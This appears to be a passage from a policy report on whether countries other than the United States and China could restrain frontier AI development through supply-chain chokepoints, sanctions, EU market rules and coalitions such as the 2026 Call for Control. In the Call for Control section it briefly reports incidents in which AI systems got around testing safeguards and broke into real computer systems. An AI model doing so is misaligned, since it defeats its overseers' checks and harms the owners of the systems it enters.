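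The United States meets both conditions for AI. Most leading developers and chip designers are under its jurisdiction, and its Commerce Department can stop their exports by sending them a letter. The European Union is slower because its member states decide on most export licences, and its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 law that allows trade restrictions in response to economic pressure, can take many months to apply. Another country's decision to build superintelligence would not count as economic pressure under that law.

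US export rules also cover some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology, as Brookings notes. These rules limit what a Dutch or Japanese company can sell to China, but they do not force it to sell to Americans. If the Netherlands stopped supplying American customers, Washington would have to retaliate by other means, such as withholding American parts.

Other countries have already used much of their leverage against China. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship its most advanced machines there, and since December 2024 American rules have blocked sales to China of South Korea's most advanced memory chips. Because these sales are already blocked, neither government can threaten to stop them. Either could offer to allow them in return for Chinese restraint, but only with American permission or by defying Washington.

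### The supply chain step by step

The table shows how strong other countries are at each step. The replacement times are rough estimates of how long the United States or China would take to meet most of its own needs.

| Step | Position of the other countries | Time to replace | What limits the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) is the only maker of the most advanced type | China: 2028 to 2030 at the earliest; the United States: probably longer than a decade | American light sources |
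| Chip fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) had about 70% of contract chipmaking revenue in 2025 | Beyond 2032 for the United States | American tools and military protection |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) had 79% of the market in mid-2025 | About three years or more | American tools, factories in China |
| Light-sensitive chemicals | Japan makes roughly 90% | One to three years | Alliance with the United States, Chinese minerals |
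| Energy and data-centre sites | Less than a fifth of AI computing capacity | One to three years per site | American chips and cloud companies |

The Dutch company ASML makes machines that print tiny circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Most of them are in Taiwan and South Korea, so the Netherlands could not do much damage to American AI companies without cutting off TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix. An embargo on new machines would also work slowly, because the installed ones would keep running. Ending maintenance would hurt sooner, and ASML can reportedly disable its machines in Taiwan remotely. But ASML makes its light sources in San Diego, so the United States could stop it from building new machines. Press reports in December 2025 described a Chinese EUV prototype that had not yet made a working chip. China's government wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project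 thought 2030 was more realistic.

Taiwan could disrupt American AI faster than any other supplier. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus about how much advanced chipmaking takes place there, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). TSMC is investing $165 billion in Arizona, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* puts the expected American share of leading-edge chipmaking at only about 28% by 2032. But Taiwan relies on American weapons, and perhaps American forces, to deter a Chinese attack. Some Taiwanese policymakers call the chip industry a "silicon shield" because the United States would not want China to control it. Using that industry against the United States would weaken the protection it is meant to provide.

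AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed them data quickly. Counterpoint Research estimated that in the second quarter of 2025 SK Hynix had 62% of this market and Samsung 17%. Micron, an American company, had the rest, and it expects a new factory in Idaho to start production in 2027. A South Korean embargo would therefore leave the United States with some supply and give Micron a reason to expand. SK Hynix and Samsung also make many of their ordinary memory chips in China, in factories that need American permission to import American equipment. Either the United States or China could retaliate against those factories.

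Japan makes the photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals that manufacturers use to pattern circuits. Many last only months in storage, so a chipmaker cannot stockpile years of supply, and testing a new supplier's product can take a year or more. A Japanese embargo would hurt chipmakers quickly, but perhaps not for long, since South Korea found other suppliers after Japan restricted such chemicals in 2019. China could also retaliate. In January 2026, after a dispute over Taiwan, Beijing banned exports of goods with military uses to the Japanese armed forces.

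Data-centre sites are easier to replace. Developers are short of computing capacity, and by May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to pay its rival xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent it, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). Countries with spare electricity therefore have something valuable to sell. But developers can build elsewhere, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused a British project, citing high energy costs and regulatory uncertainty. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a forecast that the United States and China will account for 80% of the growth in data centres' electricity use by 2030. Qatar's helium, which chipmakers use for cooling, gives the Gulf states another source of leverage. During the war with Iran in early 2026, disruption in the Strait of Hormuz raised energy and shipping costs along the AI supply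 chain, but it also hurt Qatar, which could not export freely.

### Slowing AI without stopping it

Even a complete embargo on new chips would leave the leading countries with the chips they already have. Suppose their stock of chips normally triples each year, and better algorithms also triple what each chip can do, the lowest estimate Barnett cites. Their effective computing power then grows ninefold a year. Without new chips it would still triple each year, so an advance that normally takes one year would take two. The slowdown might be larger, since researchers also need chips to test new algorithms, but development would continue.

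The export controls on China are the best test of this leverage. The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022, and Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have all limited sales since. The controls have left China with far less computing power, yet its best models remain close to the American ones. They have also led China to spend heavily on its own supply chain, which will make future embargoes less effective. Restrictions by nearly every important supplier have not stopped China, so the same suppliers probably could not stop it without the United States.

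Chokepoints can still win concessions from the United States, as China showed in 2025. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which are metals used in magnets and electronics. After it restricted exports of them in April, a shortage of magnets closed a Ford factory in Chicago for a week. China announced much broader restrictions in October, and three weeks later Trump and Xi agreed on a truce. The United States reduced some tariffs and suspended a new export rule for a year, while China suspended the October restrictions.

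China had several advantages that the other countries lack. One government controlled almost the whole supply and had already shown that it would bear the costs of a trade war. Its demands were also modest, because Washington could later reimpose any tariff it dropped. The Netherlands fared worse in the same month. It had taken control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen, and China responded by blocking exports of the chips that Nexperia finishes at its Chinese plant. Carmakers began to run short, and in November the Dutch government suspended its order. Its legal authority over the company's headquarters did not give it control of the Chinese factory that Nexperia's customers needed.

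### What past sanctions achieved

In the 2007 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Elliott and Barbara Oegg examined 204 attempts to use sanctions and judged 70 of them, or 34%, at least partly successful. Sanctions that sought modest policy changes succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 31% for those meant to weaken a country's military and 30% for those that sought other major policy changes. Requiring tests of AI models resembles the modest demands, while halting superintelligence would be a major policy change, and governments that see AI as a weapon would also see a halt as weakening their military.

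Robert Pape thought even 34% was far too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he rechecked the 40 successes reported among the 115 cases in an earlier edition and accepted only five.

| Pape's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Sanctions succeeded | 5 |
| Force decided the outcome | 18 |
| The target never conceded | 8 |
| Trade dispute, outside his definition | 6 |
| Unclear | 3 |

Pape's count would put the success rate of sanctions at about 4%. Elliott replied that Pape's standard was too strict, because governments often combine sanctions with force and the sanctions can still contribute. But Pape's count is more relevant for a coalition that hopes to avoid war. If sanctions usually need force behind them, the other countries are in a poor position, since few of them could threaten the United States or China militarily.

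Both counts may understate what economic threats can do. Daniel Drezner pointed out in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) that many targets give in before anyone imposes sanctions, and datasets of imposed sanctions miss these cases. Those datasets therefore overrepresent targets that had already decided to resist. Washington might quietly accept a modest European demand on AI testing, and nobody would record it as a successful sanction. A government determined to build superintelligence would be more likely to resist.

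Adding countries does not automatically make sanctions stronger. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (2000), Drezner asked why sanctions with broad international support had often done worse than those imposed by one country. He found that coalitions usually failed after they formed, because members gave in to domestic pressure or the chance to take over a rival's trade. Coalitions backed by an international organisation held together better. Navin Bapat and Clifton Morgan (2009), using newer data that included threatened sanctions, found that multilateral sanctions succeeded more often than unilateral ones. This makes a large coalition look more promising, but both studies support giving it a permanent organisation. The penalties in the proposed middle-power agreement would serve a similar purpose.

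Most of this research concerns targets much smaller than the United States or China. In most of Hufbauer and colleagues' cases, the countries imposing sanctions had more than ten times the target's economic output. All other countries together have about 2.2 times American output, 3.4 times Chinese output, and 1.3 times their combined output. Even a large advantage may not be enough. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, countries with more than half of world output imposed sanctions on Russia, which had about 2%, and Russia had not withdrawn by the end of 2025.

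The closest precedent for withholding a vital input from the United States is the Arab oil embargo of October 1973. It helped quadruple oil prices and gave Washington a reason to broker military disengagement between Israel and its neighbours. But the Arab producers ended the embargo after five months without getting the full Israeli withdrawal they had demanded. Americans responded by building an oil reserve and looking for other supplies. On that evidence, an embargo on chips or chipmaking machines might bring the United States to the negotiating table, but would be unlikely to make a president give up something he considered essential to national security.

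### Selling to Europe

Market access offers a less confrontational kind of pressure. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies around the world adopt European rules without any government outside Europe requiring it. Her 2020 book, *The Brussels Effect*, gives five conditions for the effect. A regulator needs a large market, the capacity to enforce rules and the will to make them strict. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers, and companies must find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere than to make separate products.

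The European Union meets these conditions much better for AI models that companies sell than for those they keep for their own research.

| Condition | Models sold in Europe | Models kept for a developer's own research |
|---|---|---|
| Large market | Met | Little effect, as there are no sales to lose |
| Capacity to enforce | Partly met | Weak, as regulators may not know the model exists |
| Strict rules | Partly met, through testing and reporting duties | Mostly not met |
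| Target that cannot move | Met, as the customers are in Europe | Not met, as research can take place in Texas |
| One standard is cheaper | Met for training, less so for filters and release dates | Not met |

The last condition, that developers can't easily offer Europe a separate product, is the least certain. Training a separate frontier model for Europe would be wasteful, so if the European Union required a change in how developers train their models, Americans would probably get the changed model too. But a developer can easily add a filter only for European users or release a product there later. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold an upcoming model from the European Union because of the unpredictable regulatory environment. This limits how much a regulator can demand, because a company will leave if compliance would cost it more than the market is worth.

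That market is valuable but not indispensable. The United States provided nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's sales in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), leaving just over a third for all other countries. If those foreign sales followed the distribution of GDP outside the United States and China, the European Union would provide about 11% of Anthropic's revenue. Foreigners account for a larger share of use than of sales. Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025) reported the company's statement in September 2025 that nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude, its chatbot, came from outside the United States. But many of those users pay little or nothing, so losing them would reduce Anthropic's revenue proportionally less than its use.

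### Europe's new powers

The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models that pose a systemic risk, which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. That threshold is ten times the one above which the MIRI draft treaty would ban training. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Most large American developers, but not Meta, have signed an accompanying code of practice that includes loss of human control among the risks developers should assess.

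To enforce these duties, the Commission can demand documents and access to a model, including its source code. It can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A withdrawal order would keep the model from European customers but would not stop the developer from using it elsewhere or training a successor.

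The maximum fine is small for a company growing as fast as Anthropic, because it depends on the previous year's revenue. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, so a fine in 2026 could not exceed about $138 million. The company earned more than that per day in the third quarter of 2026. A fine in 2027 could exceed $1 billion, but that is still small compared with what its investors hope to earn from more powerful models.

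The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or forced a model off the market in its first four months with these powers. That is a short time for a regulator to build a case, and companies may make changes privately to avoid one. But before the Commission had these powers, European officials had little influence over access to frontier models. According to AI Frontiers, the European Union obtained access to Mythos about two months after American organisations began using it to find weaknesses in their software. A regulator that sees a model so late can examine the finished product but can do little about its development.

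The AI Act also largely exempts models that a company uses only internally, provided they are not essential to its products and do not affect people's rights in Europe. A developer could therefore use a secret model to automate its own AI research, and European market rules would do little to restrict the development that most worries supporters of a halt.

### The cut-off of June 2026

Dependence on markets and suppliers is mutual, as the American cut-off of Mythos and Fable showed. Anthropic launched Fable on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it to suspend access for every foreign national, even those living in the United States or working for the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models marks a reversal*, describes the order as, by several accounts, the first export control aimed at specific AI models. Anthropic's *Statement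 on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The company considered the weakness minor but shut both models down for everyone on the day of the order.

The shutdown bears on Bradford's last condition in an unexpected way. An American rule applied worldwide because Anthropic could not quickly tell foreigners from Americans. A rule based on users' location would have been easier to apply selectively, and a future cut-off could use location instead.

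American customers got access back first. About 100 American organisations regained Mythos on 26 June, and Anthropic began restoring Mythos and Fable for everyone else on 1 July, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on releases of future models and report malicious activity, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. The terms contained nothing for foreign governments, which had no part in the decision to cut off access. There is little sign that their complaints helped to restore it.

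Europe suffered little in the short run. According to AI Frontiers, this was because the restrictions were unlikely to last and, for most purposes, customers could switch to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or to open models only months behind. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* notes that Chinese models could reportedly do most of what Fable did, though they were unlikely to match Mythos soon. Cyber defence was the main exception, because organisations wanted to find weaknesses in their software before attackers with similar models did. A longer cut-off covering every American developer would have been much harder for Europe to withstand. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model to partners the government approved.

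The episode encouraged plans for greater independence. German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* describes a European package intended to reduce dependence on American technology, and links the sense of urgency partly to the cut-off. If Europeans build alternatives, they will have less to fear from a future American threat. But buying less from American companies would also reduce their own leverage, because those companies would have less European business to lose.

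### What a month's halt would cost

If foreign customers lost access to all OpenAI and Anthropic models for a month, the two companies would lose about $3 billion in revenue, assuming each makes a third of its sales abroad. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and Anthropic's was about $17 billion. Together they earned about $9 billion a month. They would save little on computing during the halt, because they must pay for much of it whether or not they use it.

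Foreign customers would save the $3 billion but lose the work the models do for them. If this work were worth $9 billion, an invented figure, their net loss would be $6 billion with no alternative. Other models could reduce that loss. The table assumes that substitutes cost the same for the same amount of work.

| Share of the work that substitutes can do | Loss to the two developers | Loss to foreign customers |
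|---|---|---|
| None | $3 billion | $6 billion |
| Half | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| 80% | $3 billion | $1.2 billion |

When foreign customers have good substitutes for American companies' products, as they did in June 2026, the companies would lose more from a halt in sales than the customers would, and other countries could credibly threaten to stop buying. Without good substitutes, the customers would lose more, and a threat to cut them off would be more frightening. Other countries would therefore have less market leverage if what Winter-Levy and his co-authors call the frontier premium grew.

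Neither side would suffer much in a single month. Even a $6 billion loss would be about 0.1% of the other countries' monthly output. At the end of June, Anthropic held roughly $132 billion that it could spend at short notice (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*). OpenAI had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet three months later. A $3 billion loss would be about 1% of the two companies' combined reserves.

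A permanent loss of foreign customers would hurt more because both companies' spending commitments depend on rapid growth. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure contracts could total $807 billion, and OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion by the end of the decade, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Investors recently valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion. If it permanently lost a third of its revenue and its value fell in proportion, investors would lose more than $400 billion. That could make raising money harder and slow the construction of data centres.

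An American government determined to reach superintelligence could replace the money the two companies would lose. At the rate in the example, that would be $36 billion a year, about a twentieth of what five American technology companies may spend on capital projects in 2026.

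## Whether the other countries can act together

Chips, machines and customers give the other countries leverage only if enough governments use them at the same time and keep doing so for years. Governments tested their unity on AI several times in 2026, though mostly over nonbinding texts.

### The Call for Control

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September, after several incidents in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and broke into real computer systems. *A Call for Control* urges companies to test their models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It urges governments to agree on common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise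 and trusted evaluation. It also urges members of the United Nations to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

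These are safety duties rather than a halt, and the Call does not specify the thresholds or what states should do once a system crosses one. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the Call is not binding and creates neither a UN agency nor a testing regime. The Call describes testing as mandatory, but only governments can require it.

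The 22 people on the launch-day list are Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, and leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). Germany, Canada, Spain, Australia, Türkiye and the Netherlands have the largest economies among the 20. Non-Western countries also signed, including Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China and Britain did not sign, and Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil were not on the list. France was also missing at launch, and press counts differ on whether to include it.

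The table compares the signatories with the activation threshold in Amadori and Alfour's proposed agreement. The shares are approximate and come from rounded national figures for 2025, with GDP at market exchange rates.

| | Share of world GDP | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 countries at launch | 15% | 6% |
| The 20 and France | 18% | 7% |
| The 20 and the whole European Union | 25% | 9% |
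| The 20, France and India | 22% | 25% |
| **Activation threshold** | **20%** | **20%** |

The 20 countries meet neither requirement, and they have less than a third of the population they would need. Counting the whole European Union because von der Leyen signed would meet only the GDP requirement, and her signature does not commit the governments of all 27 member states. India alone could supply the missing population, as it could for the group of rich democracies considered earlier.

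Even these figures probably overstate support for a binding agreement. Signing the Call carried almost no risk for a government, whereas joining the proposed coalition would expose it to retaliation. Apart from the Netherlands, where ASML is based, the signatories also control few chokepoints in the AI supply chain.

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil-rights group, objects to the Call for a different reason. He argues that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he wants the European Union and the United States to enforce existing laws instead, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. His point about speed is fair, but European law barely covers models that companies use only internally, so enforcing it would not replace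 an international agreement.

### A divided vote at the United Nations

Two months later, the other countries were divided in a UN vote on AI. Russia had introduced a draft resolution in the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial questions and includes all 193 member states. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The committee approved it in late November by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to the UN press release cited in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russian officials counted 42 abstentions.

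The draft's official purpose was to support two bodies the General Assembly created in 2025, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on governing it. According to RAPSI, a Russian legal news agency, the draft affirms the UN's central role in discussions of non-military AI and calls for technology transfer, stronger digital sovereignty and a smaller digital divide. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, adds that the draft opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies. These provisions concern who gets AI and who discusses it, and would not limit how powerful it becomes.

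Much of the opposition was about procedure. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process before talks there had properly begun. Britain objected that the text lacked consensus, and Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called their objections mainly procedural. Japan, Switzerland and Norway also voted against it.

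During the negotiations, critics accused Russia of setting up a parallel process, quoting selectively from the Global Dialogue's summary and paying too much attention to open-source technology. Russia says it removed the most contentious passages. Its deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, blamed the result on Western resistance to sharing technology. Such resistance may explain some of the votes, but European governments also had reason to distrust a Russian text while Russia was at war with Ukraine.

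India and Brazil voted in favour, as did China, Egypt, Iran and Qatar, according to Nakanune, a Russian news site that cites the state agency TASS. India and Brazil's votes were consistent with the position they had endorsed in July 2025, when BRICS leaders meeting in Rio de Janeiro called for AI governance centred on the UN and better access to the technology for developing countries. Mexico also voted in favour, but asked members to respect the mandates the Assembly had given the panel and the dialogue.

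The full General Assembly was due to consider the draft in December, and no vote had been reported by 4 December. The same 193 states will decide, so the draft will probably pass unless many of them change their minds. If it passes, it will be a recommendation that no government has to follow.

The vote matters more for what it suggests about a future coalition. The next table adds up the countries named above on each side, plus Paraguay, which also voted against. It leaves out the United States and China, and assumes that all EU members voted as the Union's statement implied.

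| | Share of world GDP | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| Named opponents of the draft | about 30% | about 9% |
| Named supporters of the draft | about 10% | about 26% |

The opponents meet the activation threshold for economic output but not for population, while the named supporters meet only the population requirement. Counting the full list of supporters would raise their shares somewhat, but most of the world's large economies are opponents. A coalition would almost certainly need governments from both camps to meet both requirements.

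### What governments have agreed on

Governments have found it easier to agree on other texts. The table lists some of the main multilateral decisions on AI since 2023.

| Date | Decision | Support | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration on AI safety | 28 countries and the EU | For | For |
| March 2024 | American-led UN resolution on trustworthy AI | Consensus | For | For |
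| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | About 60 countries | Did not sign | For |
| August 2025 | Creation of the UN panel and dialogue | Consensus | No vote held | No vote held |
| February 2026 | Pledge on military AI | 35 of 85 countries attending | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the UN panel | 117 to 2 | Against | For |
| February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | About 90 countries and organisations | For | For |
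| September 2026 | Call for Control | 20 countries and the European Commission | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| November 2026 | Russian-drafted UN text | 79 to 57 | Against | For |

No text in the table limits what developers may build. Support was widest for texts that required little of governments, and the United States and China signed only texts that let them continue as they were.

The New Delhi Declaration came from a summit India hosted in February 2026. The first summit in the series, at Bletchley Park in England, was about safety, and its participants acknowledged that advanced AI could cause "catastrophic" harm. By New Delhi the emphasis had moved to access, skills and economic growth, and the commitments were voluntary, so the American delegation could sign without changing its position. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the summit that the United States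 totally rejected global governance of AI.

Far fewer countries signed the pledge on military AI, which asked for slightly more. At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, governments considered 20 principles, including human responsibility for weapons that use AI, clear chains of command and careful testing. Thirty-five countries signed, including Canada, Germany, France, Britain, the Netherlands and South Korea, compared with about 60 that had endorsed a similar text in Seoul in 2024. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, since each wanted responsible rules but did not want to limit itself while its rivals went ahead. Delegates also said tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate. The Russian site 72news reports that UN talks on regulating AI weapons suffered another setback in November, when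 states postponed them until 2028.

The UN's scientific panel on AI is the clearest case of other countries overruling the United States or China. The General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025, together with the Global Dialogue. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that Denmark, speaking for the European Union, and Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, supported the outcome. When the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts, the United States insisted on a recorded vote. It lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

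Losing that vote did Washington little harm, because the panel only assesses evidence and has no power over developers. The panel published its first thematic brief on the day of the Call for Control. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, welcomed both the brief and the call, and encouraged frontier AI laboratories to work with the panel. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* explains that the panel presents its annual assessment to the Global Dialogue, where governments, companies and civil society can take part. The dialogue, which first met in July 2026, cannot impose rules either.

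These bodies could still help a coalition form. A government that doubts the warnings of American companies, or of campaigners in California, may trust a panel more if it helped to appoint the members. Shared evidence could also make it easier to agree that someone had crossed a red line, if the panel could see what developers were doing. At present the panel synthesises existing research and depends on companies to volunteer anything else.

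### Access before restraint

Many governments are more afraid of being left without advanced AI than of anyone building too much of it. The immediate danger for Egypt or Brazil is that foreign companies will own the systems their schools, banks and ministries come to depend on. Technology transfer addresses that fear, while a coalition to halt development would at first restrict their access further.

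Governments could in principle meet both demands by sharing existing models widely while forbidding anyone to train much more powerful ones. The MIRI draft treaty would let people keep using the models they already have. The Call for Control also tries to combine the two demands, by asking for stronger oversight that does not widen the gap in access between countries. But it does not specify how much money, how many chips or which models poorer countries would receive. Developing countries would have little reason to accept lasting limits on a technology in return for a general promise of expertise.

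Rich countries are divided over access as well. South Korea earns a great deal from memory chips for AI hardware, and the United Arab Emirates is building data centres for American companies. The Emirates still signed the Call, which was easy because mandatory testing would not reduce demand for its data centres, though a ban on training larger models might. A government's support for testing is therefore weak evidence that it would support a halt.

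### Ties to Washington and Beijing

Many countries depend on either the United States or China, which makes it harder for them to oppose that country. Japan and South Korea rely on American forces for protection against China and North Korea, and most of Europe relies on them against Russia. These governments could support testing rules that Washington disliked, but they would find it much harder to join a coalition that threatened sanctions against the United States. Other governments depend on Chinese loans, trade or technology and would be just as reluctant to threaten Beijing.

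China is trying to turn the demand for access into diplomatic support. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. The organization would coordinate policy and help countries, especially in the Global South, develop their own AI, according to *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026). China also offers developing countries training and technical resources, and in October 2026 it called for more open-source cooperation so that these countries could use frontier AI.

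Such an organisation could benefit poorer countries, as China's open models already do. But it would be poorly suited to a coalition meant to restrain both the United States and China, because China would be its founder and host. Governments close to Washington would probably stay away, as would any that suspected its purpose was to spread Chinese technology. The other countries could then split into two groups, one with each power, and each group would be more willing to criticise the power outside it.

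The United States and China encourage that division through the positions they take. At the Security Council in September 2026, the American representative rejected global management of AI, while China called for limits and close cooperation, according to CNews, a Russian technology site. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused unnamed major powers of using monopoly and "digital hegemony" to preserve their technological lead. China therefore looks like the natural partner for countries that want rules, but it did not sign the pledge on military AI or the Call for Control. Because the United States opposes binding limits, China has not yet had to accept any.

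### Countries without the means to take part

Many governments have had little say in international AI governance. A UN advisory body reported in 2024 that 118 of the 193 member states, most of them in the Global South, were party to none of seven prominent international initiatives on AI governance. Only seven countries, all of them rich, had joined every one. Cuba told the Second Committee in November that developing countries needed a meaningful role in setting the rules. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured funding for poorer countries to participate fully in the second Global Dialogue.

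Countries may lack expertise as well as money. A country that joined an agreement on superintelligence would need specialists in chips, machine learning and intelligence analysis to judge whether a secret training run had broken it. Kenya was the only developing country among the ten founding members of an international network of AI safety institutes that governments set up in November 2024. A government without its own experts would have to take another government's word that the agreement had been broken before imposing sanctions that hurt its own economy.

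This is easier to fix than the conflicts over security or trade. Rich members of a coalition could pay for delegations and train inspectors, as the Call for Control suggests in general terms. They could also share evaluation centres, so that countries would not each need their own team. The salaries of several hundred specialists would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, a tiny fraction of what the leading companies spend on computing. But training inspectors in Zambia would not persuade its government to sanction one of the country's largest trading partners.

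### The sceptics and the best reply

Gideon Rachman, who writes on foreign affairs for the Financial Times, doubts that middle powers can act together, and plenty of evidence supports him. Middle powers have no common enemy, and a country that needs one great power's help against another will be slow to join a group that threatens both. Poland fears Russia, Japan fears China, and Denmark has had reason to fear the United States. India buys Russian oil and weapons, and its rivalry with China gives it a reason to stay close to Washington.

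The November vote on AI supports this view. The other countries split, largely along existing alignments, over a text that placed no obligations on them. A binding agreement would strain the group far more, because industries would lobby against the sanctions and the leaders could tempt members away one by one.

The best argument that middle powers can act together is that they don't have to agree on everything to cooperate on one issue. When the United States withdrew from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, in 2017, many people expected it to collapse. Japan, Canada, Australia and eight other countries revised the text and signed it without the United States in March 2018. It came into force that December, after six of them had ratified it. The members included rich and developing countries, and they still disagreed about China.

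Other countries can sometimes resist pressure together. In January 2026 President Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his plans for Greenland. The eight issued a joint statement, and the European Union prepared to retaliate. Within days, Trump dropped the threat after talks with NATO's secretary-general about a framework for Arctic security. A fall in share prices may have influenced him as much as European unity did, but none of the eight made a separate deal.

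Neither case closely resembles forcing a halt. The Pacific countries gained trade with one another and demanded nothing of the United States, while the Europeans were defending an ally's territory. To force a halt, the members would have to accept years of losses to stop something that many of them also want. The reply to Rachman is much stronger for safety duties. A dozen governments could require the same tests, recognise one another's results and share incident reports without waiting for India or asking anyone to impose sanctions. The group could start with the signatories of the Call.

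A shock that hits many countries at once might lead more of them to act together. When the United States cut off access to Mythos and Fable in June 2026, governments in every region had the same grievance, and Canada, Germany and India all had reason to look for ways to prevent another cut-off. But each country could try to secure its own access to American models through a separate deal with Washington.

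## What people in different countries say they want

A government that joined a coalition to restrain AI would have to defend that choice to its own public. Surveys suggest that people in rich democracies would be more sympathetic than people in the poorer countries whose populations the coalition needs. But answers depend heavily on the question. Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, but slightly under half choose a pause, and very few want development to stop altogether.

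### More worry in rich countries

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports surveys in 25 countries by Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organisation. Pew interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025 and surveyed Americans separately. Across the 25 countries, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. The share who were more concerned than excited ranged from 16% in South Korea to 50% in Italy and the United States.

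The median share of people who were mainly concerned about AI was 37% in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026). That figure is hard to compare with the 34% of 2025 because Pew added twelve places, mostly middle-income countries. But concern rose within several countries, including by nine points in Sweden and eight in Poland.

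The table compares rich and poorer countries in the 2026 survey, using medians from Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026).

| | 18 high-income countries | 18 middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 40% | 31% |
| More excited than concerned | 14% | 13% |
| Expect AI to mean fewer jobs | 55% | 36% |
| Not sure about jobs | 22% | 34% |
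| Expect a wider gap between rich and poor | 35% | 22% |
| Have heard or read a lot about AI | 50% | 27% |
| Have heard nothing about AI | 9% | 28% |

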